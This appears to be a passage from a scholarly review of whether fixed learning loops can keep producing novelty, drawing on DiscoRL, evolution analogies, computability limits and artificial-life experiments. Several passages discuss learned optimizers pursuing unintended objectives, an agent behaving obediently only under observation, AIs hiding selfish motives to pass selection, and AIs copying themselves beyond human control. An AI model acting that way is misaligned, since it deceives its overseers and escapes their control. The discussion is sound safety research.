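An audit by Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, gives a more mixed picture of Disco103. The rule keeps a running memory of an agent's training. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle, the rule worked well when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from a thousandth to a thousand. With the memory held at zero, it no longer worked well when the rewards shrank below their normal size. Luo also reversed the game's controls partway through training and compared Disco103 with DQN, an older human-designed algorithm, on a summary measure of performance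 after the switch. Disco103 led by 0.516 when the two had different capacities for storing and relearning old experience, but DQN led by 0.090 once Luo matched the capacities. Disco103 beat DQN on one continuous task and lost to it on another.

Other searches have found useful rules. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) searches over complete update rules while keeping the agent's architecture and the training loop fixed. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), evolved algorithms improved on the researchers' own version of SAC, a standard method, by a median of 39.8% across 17 tasks, most in simulated robot control. A simulated cheetah's score more than doubled, but a four-legged robot's walking score rose by only 0.9%.

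These results are strong evidence that a fixed outer procedure can produce a better learner than people have designed by hand, but weaker evidence about what aims such a learner would have. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish learned optimizers from meta-optimization, in which engineers deliberately task a system with producing a good optimizer. DiscoRL is meta-optimization, and the experiments do not show an optimizer arising unintentionally or having an objective that its designers did not want.

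### Who will design the inner learner?

Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will be developed the way evolution produced human brains. Byrnes defines the analogy as having three parts: an automated outer search finds an inner algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the inner algorithm is generally intelligent without further help from the search. Byrnes expects at most two of these to hold.

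One reason is that automated search is best at finding complicated algorithms that run quickly, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and can take weeks to run. An outer search that must wait weeks or months for each result gets too little information to design a learning algorithm from scratch, and engineers would lose patience and look for the fault themselves. Byrnes also argues that an algorithm found inside a general-purpose network would run inefficiently, because neither programmers nor their software tools could detect what it was doing and choose suitable operations for it.

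Byrnes therefore prefers to compare the human genome to the code engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to a training run. On this view, the outer algorithm keeps running while the system is in use. People can't learn linear algebra without changing their synapses, and Byrnes doubts that a model like GPT-3 could build up a large body of new knowledge in its activations alone.

In the comments, one reader objected that researchers had already evolved learning algorithms, citing a 2021 search that rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a basic reinforcement-learning method. Byrnes replied that the search had filled in only one missing piece of a large human-written program, at most 104 bits of information, and that its designers had made sure the known method was among the options. Other commenters considered GPT-3's in-context learning a learned algorithm that people do not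 understand. One added that a model could store new knowledge in an external memory instead of its weights. Frozen models now do this on a modest scale by writing and reading memory files.

Before Byrnes wrote, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had reported an automated method that discovered a whole update rule, including its own alternative to value functions, the estimates of future reward that many human-designed rules rely on. Byrnes allowed that people might not design every learning algorithm, but thought it significant that no exception had led to state-of-the-art results. DiscoRL is now an exception with such results. Its rule is a neural network that started out random, and the outer procedure gets feedback long before an agent finishes learning, which avoids part of the problem of slow trials. The amount of human design around it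 still fits Byrnes's expectations.

Even if Byrnes is right, a fixed loop gives little protection, because a human-designed learning algorithm can still produce a system with the wrong aims. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems either way and says he does not know which route would be safer.

### What evolution implies about sudden change

The evolution analogy also supports a prediction called the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new domains and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humans' sudden gain in abilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most species, according to Pope, death erases what the animal learned, and only a slight change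 in the genes carries over. Human culture passes on some of what people learn, and if just one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

AI training has no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. Developers don't normally run billions of steps of inner learning, delete the result and then make one small outer adjustment. During training, the frozen network in the lever experiment made about 100 choices per weight update, far fewer than 1.2 billion.

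Pope also disputes the lesson about aims. In the maze example, a single trained agent meets new conditions. Modern humans' brains, however, learned in the modern environment from the start, so ancestral and modern people are more like two separate training runs. This is a good objection to using birth rates as evidence of how a trained agent will behave after deployment. It is weaker against the more basic point that an outer loop can select learners for one thing and get learners that aim for another. Pope accepts that point for evolution, calling the mismatch an easily predicted result of its two-level process, but denies that ordinary AI training has the same structure.

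Pope's account of history has critics too. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls it misleading about evolutionary history and quotes the claim that everything an animal learns disappears when it dies. Another reader asked why humanity made a second leap with farming, long after culture began.

If Pope is right about culture, the example also weakens the case against self-modifying systems. Pope notes that human abilities increased greatly while brain architecture changed very little, and that people could not redesign their brains. On this account, the leap needed a way to keep and share what individuals had learned, which an archive or a memory file could provide under fixed rules. Pope still thinks AI could progress rapidly by contributing to AI research or seeking out its own training data, but expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and thinks alignment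 methods will mostly keep working.

### Blind selection and domestication

A broader worry is that selection itself produces dangerous aims. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competing AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: they vary, some do better than others, and later systems inherit features from earlier ones. Natural selection tends to favour selfish creatures, so he expects it to favour selfish AIs.

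Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs because they decide which animals reproduce, and an aggressive dog often leaves no offspring. AI developers likewise decide which systems to keep, copy and release. Blind selection, where only survival and reproduction count, produces selfishness much more readily than selection by people with other preferences. Competition doesn't have to change this. Flying became safer even as airlines competed for passengers, partly because of regulation and customers who cared about safety.

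Boudry and Friederich qualify this reassurance in two ways. First, domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe, since an army could breed them to be lethal. Second, they agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become a grave danger if they began to copy themselves without human control and compete for resources, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. This could happen without any change to the rules by which the AIs vary or learn, if humans lost control over which ones reproduce.

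Boudry and Friederich also quote Darwin on a limitation of breeders: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This matters for learned objectives because a developer who selects for obedience selects systems that behave obediently under observation, like the red-seeking agent that behaved perfectly in every training maze. Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide selfish motives to get through selection. They answer that it would already need to be selfish, which is what Hendrycks's argument was supposed to explain. That works against his claim that selection gradually breeds selfishness, but they acknowledge that it does not rule out training producing a hidden objective in some other way.

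### Where the two cases part

Both cases accept that a fixed loop can produce something more sophisticated than itself. They differ on four questions:

1. Must a fixed rule eventually stop producing anything new? The case for fixed loops needs progress to level off before it becomes dangerous. The opposing case needs only enough room for a capable inner learner to appear first.
2. How much capability does an editable loop add, compared with a fixed one given the same resources? If the gain is small, fixing the loop removes little of the danger.
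3. How do agents found by fixed search behave outside the conditions in which the evaluator scored them? Hubinger and colleagues argue that some could competently pursue the wrong thing, but their theory does not establish that any will.
4. Which hazards does self-modification add, and which of them can designers prevent by keeping certain parts fixed? An editable loop could be more dangerous even if fixed loops are far from safe.

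## Whether a fixed rule must run out of novelty

The case for fixed loops holds only if an unchanging rule runs out of new results before it produces anything dangerous. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several limits on what such a rule can do. The simplest limits apply to closed systems, which receive nothing from outside, whether or not those systems rewrite themselves.

### When a closed system must repeat itself

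A closed, deterministic system with w bits of memory has 2ʷ possible states, and each state determines the next. After 2ʷ steps, its history contains 2ʷ + 1 states, counting the first, so at least one must have occurred twice. Once a state recurs, the system repeats the same cycle forever. With three bits, the first repeat occurs within eight steps.

The limit doubles with every added bit, so it soon stops mattering in practice. A state of 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possibilities. A machine that had taken 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have taken only about 4 × 10³⁵ steps. Most rules repeat well before the limit. A rule picked at random from all possible rules typically revisits a state after about 1.25 × 2^(w/2) steps. For 300 bits, that is still about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps, several billion times as many as the machine would have taken.

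A system can also stop producing novelty long before it runs out of states, as the bit-string search does when it reaches all ones.

A closed system cannot get past the recurrence limit by editing its own code, because the code takes up some of the same w bits. More memory or outside input would raise the limit, and a fixed loop can have both.

### Cellular automata with changing rules

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) makes the most direct experimental case that changing the rule matters. The experiments use cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and all update at once. In the simplest kind, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible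 rules.

The researchers joined the ends of a row to make a ring, which they called the organism. Its surroundings could affect it only by changing its rule. They counted a run as open-ended if it met two conditions, which differ from those of Hughes and colleagues:

- Unbounded evolution: the organism's sequence of states, or its sequence of rules, goes on for more than 2ʷ steps without repeating, where w is the organism's width in cells.
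- Innovation: an isolated ring of the same width could not produce the organism's sequence of states under any single fixed rule.

They compared three ways of changing the rule.

- State-dependent: a second ring, the environment, runs under its own fixed rule. For every three-cell pattern present in the organism, the program compares how common the pattern is in the two rings. If it is at least as common in the organism, the program flips the organism's output for that pattern. The next rule therefore depends on the organism's state, its current rule and the environment's state.
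- Externally driven: the environment has eight cells, and their values become the eight outputs of the organism's next rule. The organism's own state has no influence.
- Random: at every step, each of the eight outputs flips with probability one half.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that were open-ended.

| Organism width | Fixed rule | State-dependent, environment of equal width | State-dependent, environment 2.5 times as wide | Externally driven | Random |
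|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.38 | 9.65 | 11.54 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.03 | 5.82 | 0.27 | 0.0052 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

With an environment of equal width, state-dependent rules scored between 0.02% and 3.41%. Externally driven rules scored higher at widths 3 to 6, but their score fell from 42.47% to 0.7% as the organism got wider, and a large sample of organisms eight or more cells wide contained no open-ended runs. The random runs all ended up alternating between all zeros and all ones.

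State-dependent rules did better with larger environments. For organisms of width 7, they scored 0 when the environment was half as wide as the organism, then 1.06%, 2.95%, 4.39% and 5.34% as the environment grew to two and a half times the organism's width. Adams and colleagues conclude that this is the only one of the three methods that scales, because it can be used unchanged with an environment of any size. They also found that the organisms mostly used rules that produce simple patterns when left unchanged, so the complexity came from switching between rules.

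These results are only weak evidence that fixed loops must run out of novelty, because fixed rules score zero by construction. An isolated ring of w cells must repeat within 2ʷ steps, so it fails the first condition. A section of a larger ring can run longer without repeating, but it fails the second condition because a fixed rule on the larger ring produces all its behavior. The two conditions therefore exclude Rule 30, a fixed rule that keeps generating new patterns when its boundaries are open.

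The systems are also tiny, so "unbounded" means longer than 8 steps at width 3 and longer than 128 at width 7. The comparison between methods also partly reflects the size of the environment. The externally driven organism always had eight cells of environment, nearly three times its own width at width 3 but barely more than its width at width 7. The figure for state-dependent rules with the largest environment also fell with width, from 28.14% to 5.34%.

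A changing rule was not enough by itself, since an earlier model with self-referring rules but no outside influence showed no unbounded evolution. In the state-dependent runs, the organism, its rule and its environment also form a closed deterministic system. When the organism and environment both have width 7, this system has 22 bits (7 for the organism, 8 for its rule and 7 for the environment). One fixed procedure updates all of them, so the system must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. Adams and colleagues accept that open-endedness in their sense can belong only to part of a system. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed rule for the whole system can produce open-endedness in part of it.

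AI training has a similar structure. A fixed training loop changes a network's weights, and therefore the rule the network follows, in response to the network's behaviour and surroundings. The network is more like the organism with state-dependent rules than the one with a fixed rule.

### How much information a closed program can add

Another limit concerns information. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a low K because a short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a K of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list can reproduce it.

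Now take a closed, deterministic program and let it run for t steps. To describe its state at that point, it is enough to give the program, including its starting data, and the number t. Anyone with these two things can rerun the program and stop at the right moment. So

K(state at step t) ≤ K(program) + K(t) + c,

where c is a small constant. Writing down t takes about log₂ t bits, plus a much smaller amount to mark where the number ends. After 10¹⁸ steps, the state's complexity can exceed the program's by only about 60 bits, roughly the information in eight characters of plain text.

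This derivation also applies to a program that rewrites its own code, because such a program still has a starting state, and rerunning it from that state reproduces all its rewrites. Yampolskiy reports a related proof by Matt Mahoney that the nth version of a self-improving program has a complexity of at most order log n. Yampolskiy took this to imply that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

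That conclusion follows only if gaining ability requires gaining complexity. Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* that it does not. He imagines a short program that simulates a universe in which life evolves, builds a civilization and develops mathematics for trillions of years. The civilization has a Kolmogorov complexity of perhaps 400 bits, the length of the program. Adding random bits to a person, by contrast, would greatly increase their complexity without giving them new skills. Yudkowsky treats the complexity gain in a closed system as exactly zero, which leaves out a log t term too small to affect his argument.

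He also answers a more technical version of the worry, that a solver must take in complexity from outside to get better. The worry arises because no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually halt, and a given solver can handle all programs only up to a size slightly above its own complexity. Real solvers fall far short of that limit, so they can improve a great deal without any increase in complexity.

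For example, suppose a Go program learns entirely by playing itself, using random numbers generated from a short seed. Its network may have millions of weights, but their Kolmogorov complexity is no more than that of the training code, the seed and the number of steps combined. The information bound therefore does not rule out superhuman play.

Such a program gains the results of work already done. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), by a Google DeepMind researcher, uses the term computational depth for the least work needed to produce an object from a near-shortest description. A chess endgame table, which lists the results of positions with few pieces left, has a short description because the rules of chess determine every entry. Producing the table takes a lot of computation, but an engine that has it can skip that computation in every later game. Sunehag applies the same idea to recursive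 self-improvement, where each successor must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work. A forum reply, *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, similarly argues that a program can improve itself by finding faster programs that do the same thing.

The same reply points out that a short, fixed interpreter can run programs of any complexity, because the extra complexity is in the data it reads. A fixed loop that reads the internet, receives sensor readings or is graded by people is not closed, so the 60-bit limit does not apply to it. For language models, Chen, Wang and Qu describe an impossibility result by Zenil, who argues that models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless an outside signal keeps arriving or the system can build symbolic models. They also describe a position paper by Schaul, who is more hopeful and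 argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and matches the target, its experience is broad enough and it has enough capacity. His conditions do not include an editable improvement procedure.

### Growth that no algorithm can predict

A program that counts upward forever reaches numbers of increasing Kolmogorov complexity, but it is hardly creative. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2018) therefore uses measures that give low scores to both random and very regular objects. One of these, sophistication, splits a near-shortest description of an object into a program that captures its structure and leftover data that has none, and counts only the program's length. The paper calls a system strongly open-ended if its complexity on such a measure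 keeps rising without large drops.

They also define a system's state as adapted if a short program can work out the environment from it. A bacterium that can find food, for example, carries usable information about where food tends to be. Their main theorem is that if a system goes on adapting for ever and its adapted states show strongly open-ended growth, no algorithm can identify more than finitely many of the times at which it adapts.

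The proof shows that if such an algorithm existed, the complexity of the adapted states would have to keep returning to values of order log log i, where i is the number of adapted states so far. Since log₂ log₂ i is only about 6 even for i = 10¹⁸, steady growth is incompatible with a computable schedule.

The theorem allows a fixed rule to pass through ever more complex adapted states, but it rules out a general method for predicting when they will arrive, even given a complete description of the rule, the starting state and the environment. This weakens a natural reason for trusting fixed loops, which is that people can tell what a loop will do by reading its code. However, the theorem concerns endless runs. People can still watch any finite run, and the theorem gives no estimate of how surprising the first million steps will be.

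It is also unclear how many real systems it describes. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of strong open-endedness, based on a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin in which programs evolve by mutation to name ever larger numbers. No computer could run their version, because each step requires solving the halting problem. They conjecture that similar limits hold for every adequate measure of complexity, but acknowledge that a known algorithm for generating highly structured strings seems to contradict this.

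### A fixed search that tries every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a fixed procedure that can match any other program on a broad class of problems, apart from a constant factor in speed. *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field by Marcus Hutter, introduces the idea with two algorithms. If nobody knows which is faster on a given problem, a computer can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster one alone. Levin's universal search extends the method to all possible programs.

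There are infinitely many programs, so the search cannot give them all equal shares of the time. It proceeds in rounds, each with twice the budget of the one before. In a round with a budget of T steps, it runs every program of up to log₂ T bits, giving a program of L bits T·2⁻ᴸ steps. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total within T steps. The search checks each answer a program produces and discards it if it is wrong.

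*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) analyzes the search's running time. Suppose a program of length L solves the problem, and running it and checking its answer takes t steps. The search succeeds once the program's share of a round's budget, T·2⁻ᴸ, reaches t, so T must be about 2ᴸ·t steps. The earlier rounds together take no more steps than the last one, so the whole search takes at most about 2ᴸ⁺¹·t steps. The factor 2ᴸ⁺¹ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem.

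Universal search is a fixed procedure that tries every possible program. A self-modifying program also starts as a finite string, so the search will eventually run it, let it rewrite itself and check its answers. Given enough memory, the search therefore eventually solves any problem the self-modifying program solves, as long as solutions are easy to check. In this idealized setting, self-modification adds speed but doesn't make more problems solvable.

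Leaving out the final doubling, universal search is slower by a factor of about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is only as long as about a dozen characters of text. If each program takes a microsecond to run, the search needs a second or two for the first but may need millions of times the age of the universe for the second.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) reduces the multiplying factor to 5 by also searching for proofs that a program is correct and runs within a given time. But this adds a fixed start-up time that can be larger still, so Hutter's method is no more practical.

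A better way to reduce the factor is to start with a good guess about which programs are likely to work. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, by Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes a version of the search in which each program p gets a share of time equal to a probability P(p) chosen in advance. The slowdown is then about 1/P(p). Suppose a designer is unsure whether to use depth-first or breadth-first search. The wrong choice can slow the work by a factor of 10,000 or more, while giving each half the time slows it by at most a factor of 2.

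This helps explain how a loop with fixed rules can be practical when a language model proposes the programs, as in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. The model concentrates the search on programs that resemble ones people have written. If it proposes a useful 100-bit program once in a million attempts, the factor of 10³⁰ falls to a million without any change to the loop's rules.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003) argues in *Gödel Machines* that even a constant slowdown can matter. He objects that universal search can never improve its own method, so it is always slowed by the same factor, which he puts at typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He proposes a self-modifying machine that can remove such factors whenever it can prove that doing so is worthwhile.

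The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures success. It then works as follows:

1. The problem solver acts in the environment while the proof searcher runs alongside it.
2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, together with possible proofs about them.
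3. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is and continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The comparison in step 3 keeps the machine from accepting a small improvement that would block a larger one. Waiting leaves open the chance of finding a better rewrite later, so a proof that rewriting now is better must account for that chance, as well as for the rewrite's effect on all later rewrites. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial proof search.

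Rewrites can do much more than speed up a subroutine. A machine with a known lifetime of 100 years might prove that it would earn more reward by spending the first 10 years building faster hardware. Universal search could not handle such a task, because checking one candidate plan could take the machine's whole lifetime. The machine can instead prove in advance which plan is better, if its axioms are strong enough.

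The Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose value it lacks the time or memory to prove. Its initial proof searcher is a form of universal search, so finding the first useful proof can involve the same kind of huge slowdown that the machine is meant to remove. Schmidhuber ends with the practical problem of choosing which theorems to supply at the start to keep this first search short.

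His objection still matters when assessing danger. A system that needs 10³⁰ times as long to reach a harmful capability is safe for all practical purposes, even if a theorem guarantees that it will get there. If self-modification removes that delay, the two systems present very different risks. But training data, a well-chosen starting model or a better design by human engineers can also remove much of the delay without giving the system any access to its own improvement procedure. Theory does not settle how much of the remaining delay only self-modification could remove.

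### Which kinds of novelty a fixed loop can reach

In the limits so far, any new state counts as novel, but some novelties matter much more than others. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of novelty, building on work by Banzhaf and colleagues. Each kind is defined relative to a model, the set of concepts and variables an observer uses to describe the system when it starts.

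| Kind of novelty | What it requires of the observer's model | Example among simulated creatures |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | No change: new values or combinations of things already in the model | A limb of a length not seen before |
| Expansive | A change to the model, using concepts the observer already has | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | A new concept | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

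A fixed loop can produce exploratory novelty, and the supply may never run out in practice. Taylor notes that a fixed, finite space can contain so many useful designs that evolution could not visit them all in the lifetime of the universe. But a large space is not enough to keep the search moving. If individuals do not interact and the rules for scoring and variation stay the same, a population climbs to a local optimum and stops. Letting the rules of variation evolve can free the population from that optimum, but it will still stop once it reaches the best possible score.

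A system keeps exploring only if what succeeds keeps changing. This can happen under a fixed scoring rule if the competitors change. A predator's hunting method may stop working when its prey evolves, and a Go program's old strategy may stop winning in self-play when its opponent improves.

Expansive and transformational novelty depend more on the world and the materials the system works with. Biological evolution produced flight and vision without adding new physics, because the laws of physics and chemistry already made them possible. As Taylor explains, an observer's model had left out part of the space of possible organisms, and the space itself did not grow.

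Taylor describes two ways in which evolution reaches those parts. In the first, a previously irrelevant property of a component becomes useful. For example, a structure that evolved for its strength might also respond to light. In the second, combining parts produces a function that none of them had. Arranging instructions into a program can produce an entirely new behaviour, whereas connecting batteries in series only gives a higher voltage. Loops that search for programs therefore have materials suited to the second route. Many simulated worlds offer little for the first, because their components have few properties beyond those the programmer needed.

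Taylor does see an advantage in letting a system carry out its own variation, development and evaluation. If a programmer writes a rule for changing a hard-coded process, the process can change only in the ways the rule allows. If the process is made of the same materials as everything else in the system, its capacity to evolve can itself evolve. The biologist Conrad Waddington made a similar demand in 1969, writing that new mutations "must actually be able to rewrite the programmes" instead of only inserting new parameters. But Waddington was writing about the programs inside organisms, and a fixed loop whose candidates are programs can rewrite those programs freely without changing its own rules.

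A fixed loop can therefore produce all three kinds of novelty in principle, if it has a rich enough world, suitable building blocks and a changing standard of success. A loop confined to one simple simulated task may produce only exploratory novelty. A loop that trains agents to write software and use real computers gives them materials that combine in new ways and an environment with many properties its designers never listed. Transformational novelty is the hardest kind to test for in advance, because by definition it falls outside the concepts the observers started with.

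## What artificial evolution has and has not produced

In theory, a fixed rule can keep producing new things for longer than anyone could run it, provided its world is rich enough. Researchers have run such rules on computers since the 1950s, and since the 1990s they have measured whether the novelty continues. In most of the early systems they measured, it levelled off. Some later experiments that kept the search rule but changed something else help explain why.

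### Parasites in Tierra

The organisms in Tierra are short computer programs that copy themselves. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, started Tierra with one hand-written program of 80 instructions, in a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Copying occasionally flips a bit, and once memory is about 80% full, the system starts killing programs to make space. Tierra has no scoring function, so a program succeeds by leaving copies.

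Each program can write only to its own memory, but it can run code belonging to its neighbours. A change to a single bit in instruction 42 makes a program treat the middle of its code as the end, so it copies only the first 45 instructions and leaves out the copying routine. The short offspring cannot reproduce alone, but they can run the copying routine of a full-length neighbour. These parasites typically appeared within a few million executed instructions. Programs that resisted them evolved next, followed by parasites that got around the resistance, and then by "hyper-parasites" that took over a parasite's processor and made it copy them instead. Later programs could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

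Ray designed a language in which these strategies could arise, without designing any of the strategies himself. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks the program. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and programs find a piece of code by matching a pattern instead of giving a numerical address, so many more mutations leave a working program. Ray also ran everything on a simulated computer, partly because programs evolving in real machine code might have become hard-to-remove viruses.

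Ray called the result open-ended. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), Standish tested one aspect of this claim by measuring how much of each program's code affected its behaviour. Each instruction counted for between zero, if it could change freely without any effect, and one, if it could not change without affecting behaviour. Over a run of 6 billion executed instructions, program length rose from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but complexity did not rise. Of the 26 types Standish analysed, the most complex was the ancestor Ray had written, at about 70 instructions. A 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through the run scored about 34.

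The run was not especially long, and the measure depends on which behaviours count as the same. Still, Standish reports a common view that Tierra and its successor Avida adapt quickly to a simple environment and then exhaust the possibilities it offers.

### Rewarding the steps in Avida

Avida's programs also copy themselves, but they do not interact directly as Tierra's do. Its designers gave them something else to adapt to by granting extra processor time to programs that perform specified calculations. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* describes critics' complaint that these outside tasks were included "to prevent evolution stagnating". The programs did become more complex with the tasks in place.

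Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used Avida to find out how much the choice of tasks matters. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. The only logic operation in Avida's language is NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU takes at least five NANDs. Performing a function multiplied a program's energy supply by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of NANDs the function needs, so the factor ranged from 2 for the easiest functions to 32 for EQU.

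Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any of the nine functions. The researchers then changed only which functions earned a reward.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they tested more program variants on average than the populations rewarded for every function, 21.5 million against 12.2 million. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the starting length, and without smaller rewards for simpler functions, nothing kept the parts of a solution in the population until the rest appeared. EQU evolved at least once under every set of rewards that left out one or two simpler functions, so no particular one was essential.

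The researchers could also trace every ancestor of a successful program. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th mutational step. It depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. The step just before it had broken the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A fixed loop can therefore get past a harmful step, at least when the population is large enough to keep a few less fit programs alive for a generation.

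By the 306th step, this population's leading line of programs performed all nine functions in the reward table, so the programs could gain further only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Comparing software with fossils

Comparing such systems with life on Earth required a measure that applies to both. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed a set of activity statistics. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) used these statistics to compare an artificial world with the fossil record.

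The method divides an evolving system into components, such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. A component's activity is the number of time steps it has existed so far, and it counts toward the total and the mean only while the component is still present. Three components that have lasted 10, 4 and 1 steps have a total activity of 15 and a mean of 5. The total equals the mean multiplied by the number of components, which is called diversity. Another statistic, new activity, measures whether recent components are lasting long enough to suggest that they are useful.

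A component can also persist by luck. To account for this, the researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the system in which births and deaths happen at the same times as in the original but to randomly chosen individuals. They count only activity above the shadow's level as adaptation.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where the researchers found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
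| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at moderate settings |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | Fossil record |

John Holland's Echo is a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. Researchers varied its mutation rate, how often agents met and how quickly living used up their resources, and never found class 3. They suspected that no artificial system of the time would reach it. An earlier comparison, in 1997, gave a similar result for two other programs, Evita and Bugs.

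The comparison somewhat favors the biosphere. Fossils have no neutral shadow, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. Recent rocks also yield more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. The biosphere also had a planet's resources and, in that dataset, more than 500 million years, whereas Echo ran on a computer and simulated a single site.

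### Geb passes the test

In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), Alastair Channon reported the first artificial system to reach class 3. In this system, called Geb, agents live on a grid of 400 squares and can turn, move forward, and mate with or kill the agent in front of them. Each agent's neural network grows according to rules in its genome, and genomes can get longer. The rules for mutation and mating never change. As in Tierra, there is no outside score, so whether an agent leaves offspring depends on what it and its neighbours do.

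Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents that Actively Process* (2006) gives a fuller account of the first stages. In every run, the first species to take over consisted of agents that spun in circles while trying to kill and mate, stimulating one another's networks with their signals. Then "rebels" evolved, which turned to face the spinners and attacked them. After that, the networks became too complicated to interpret.

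After Geb passed the test, Channon found two faults in it. The shadow drifts further from the real population the longer a run lasts, so it becomes a poor baseline. And if diversity is limited, one component that never disappears can make the mean activity rise forever. With 50 components, it adds a fiftieth of a step to the mean at every step, even if nothing else lasts. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps, corrected each component's activity separately, and required the median to keep rising as well. Geb still passed in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population nearly died out or the only surviving species stopped reproducing.

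Stout and Spector then tried to produce false positives on the revised test, using random drift, fixed scoring functions and scoring functions that changed at regular intervals. None of these systems reached class 3. The researchers concluded that a system needs a standard that keeps requiring innovations without making the old ones useless, which a simple scoring function probably cannot provide. This is some of the best experimental support for the claim that fixed loops level off, but it applies only to loops with simple evaluators. Geb's rules were also fixed, but what counted as success changed as the other agents evolved.

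That cannot be the whole explanation, because Tierra and Echo also had interacting agents and no outside score, yet Echo stayed bounded. The systems differ in so many ways that comparing them does not show which difference mattered.

### How much a pass is worth

Geb reached class 3 because its useful components lasted and new ones kept arriving. The number of different components was necessarily limited, because the world was small and each network could have at most 20 neurons. Later experiments raised those limits, and Channon reports in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024) that the most complex agents gained genes only in proportion to the logarithm of the limits. Each doubling of the world's width, with a matching increase in the room for larger networks, added fewer than two active genes. If that trend continued, raising the maximum population from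 6,400 to 6.4 quadrillion would take the most complex agent from about 16 active genes to about 53, compared with about 20,000 genes in a roundworm.

Growth of this kind has no ceiling but could be far too slow to matter. As of 2024, Geb was the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the stricter test. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) have since applied that test to simulated agents that eat one another, in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*. Total activity appeared to grow without limit in 8 of 20 runs, but none passed once they subtracted the shadow's activity. They judged the curves by eye and treated genes as the components, and they acknowledge that the result might differ for individuals or species.

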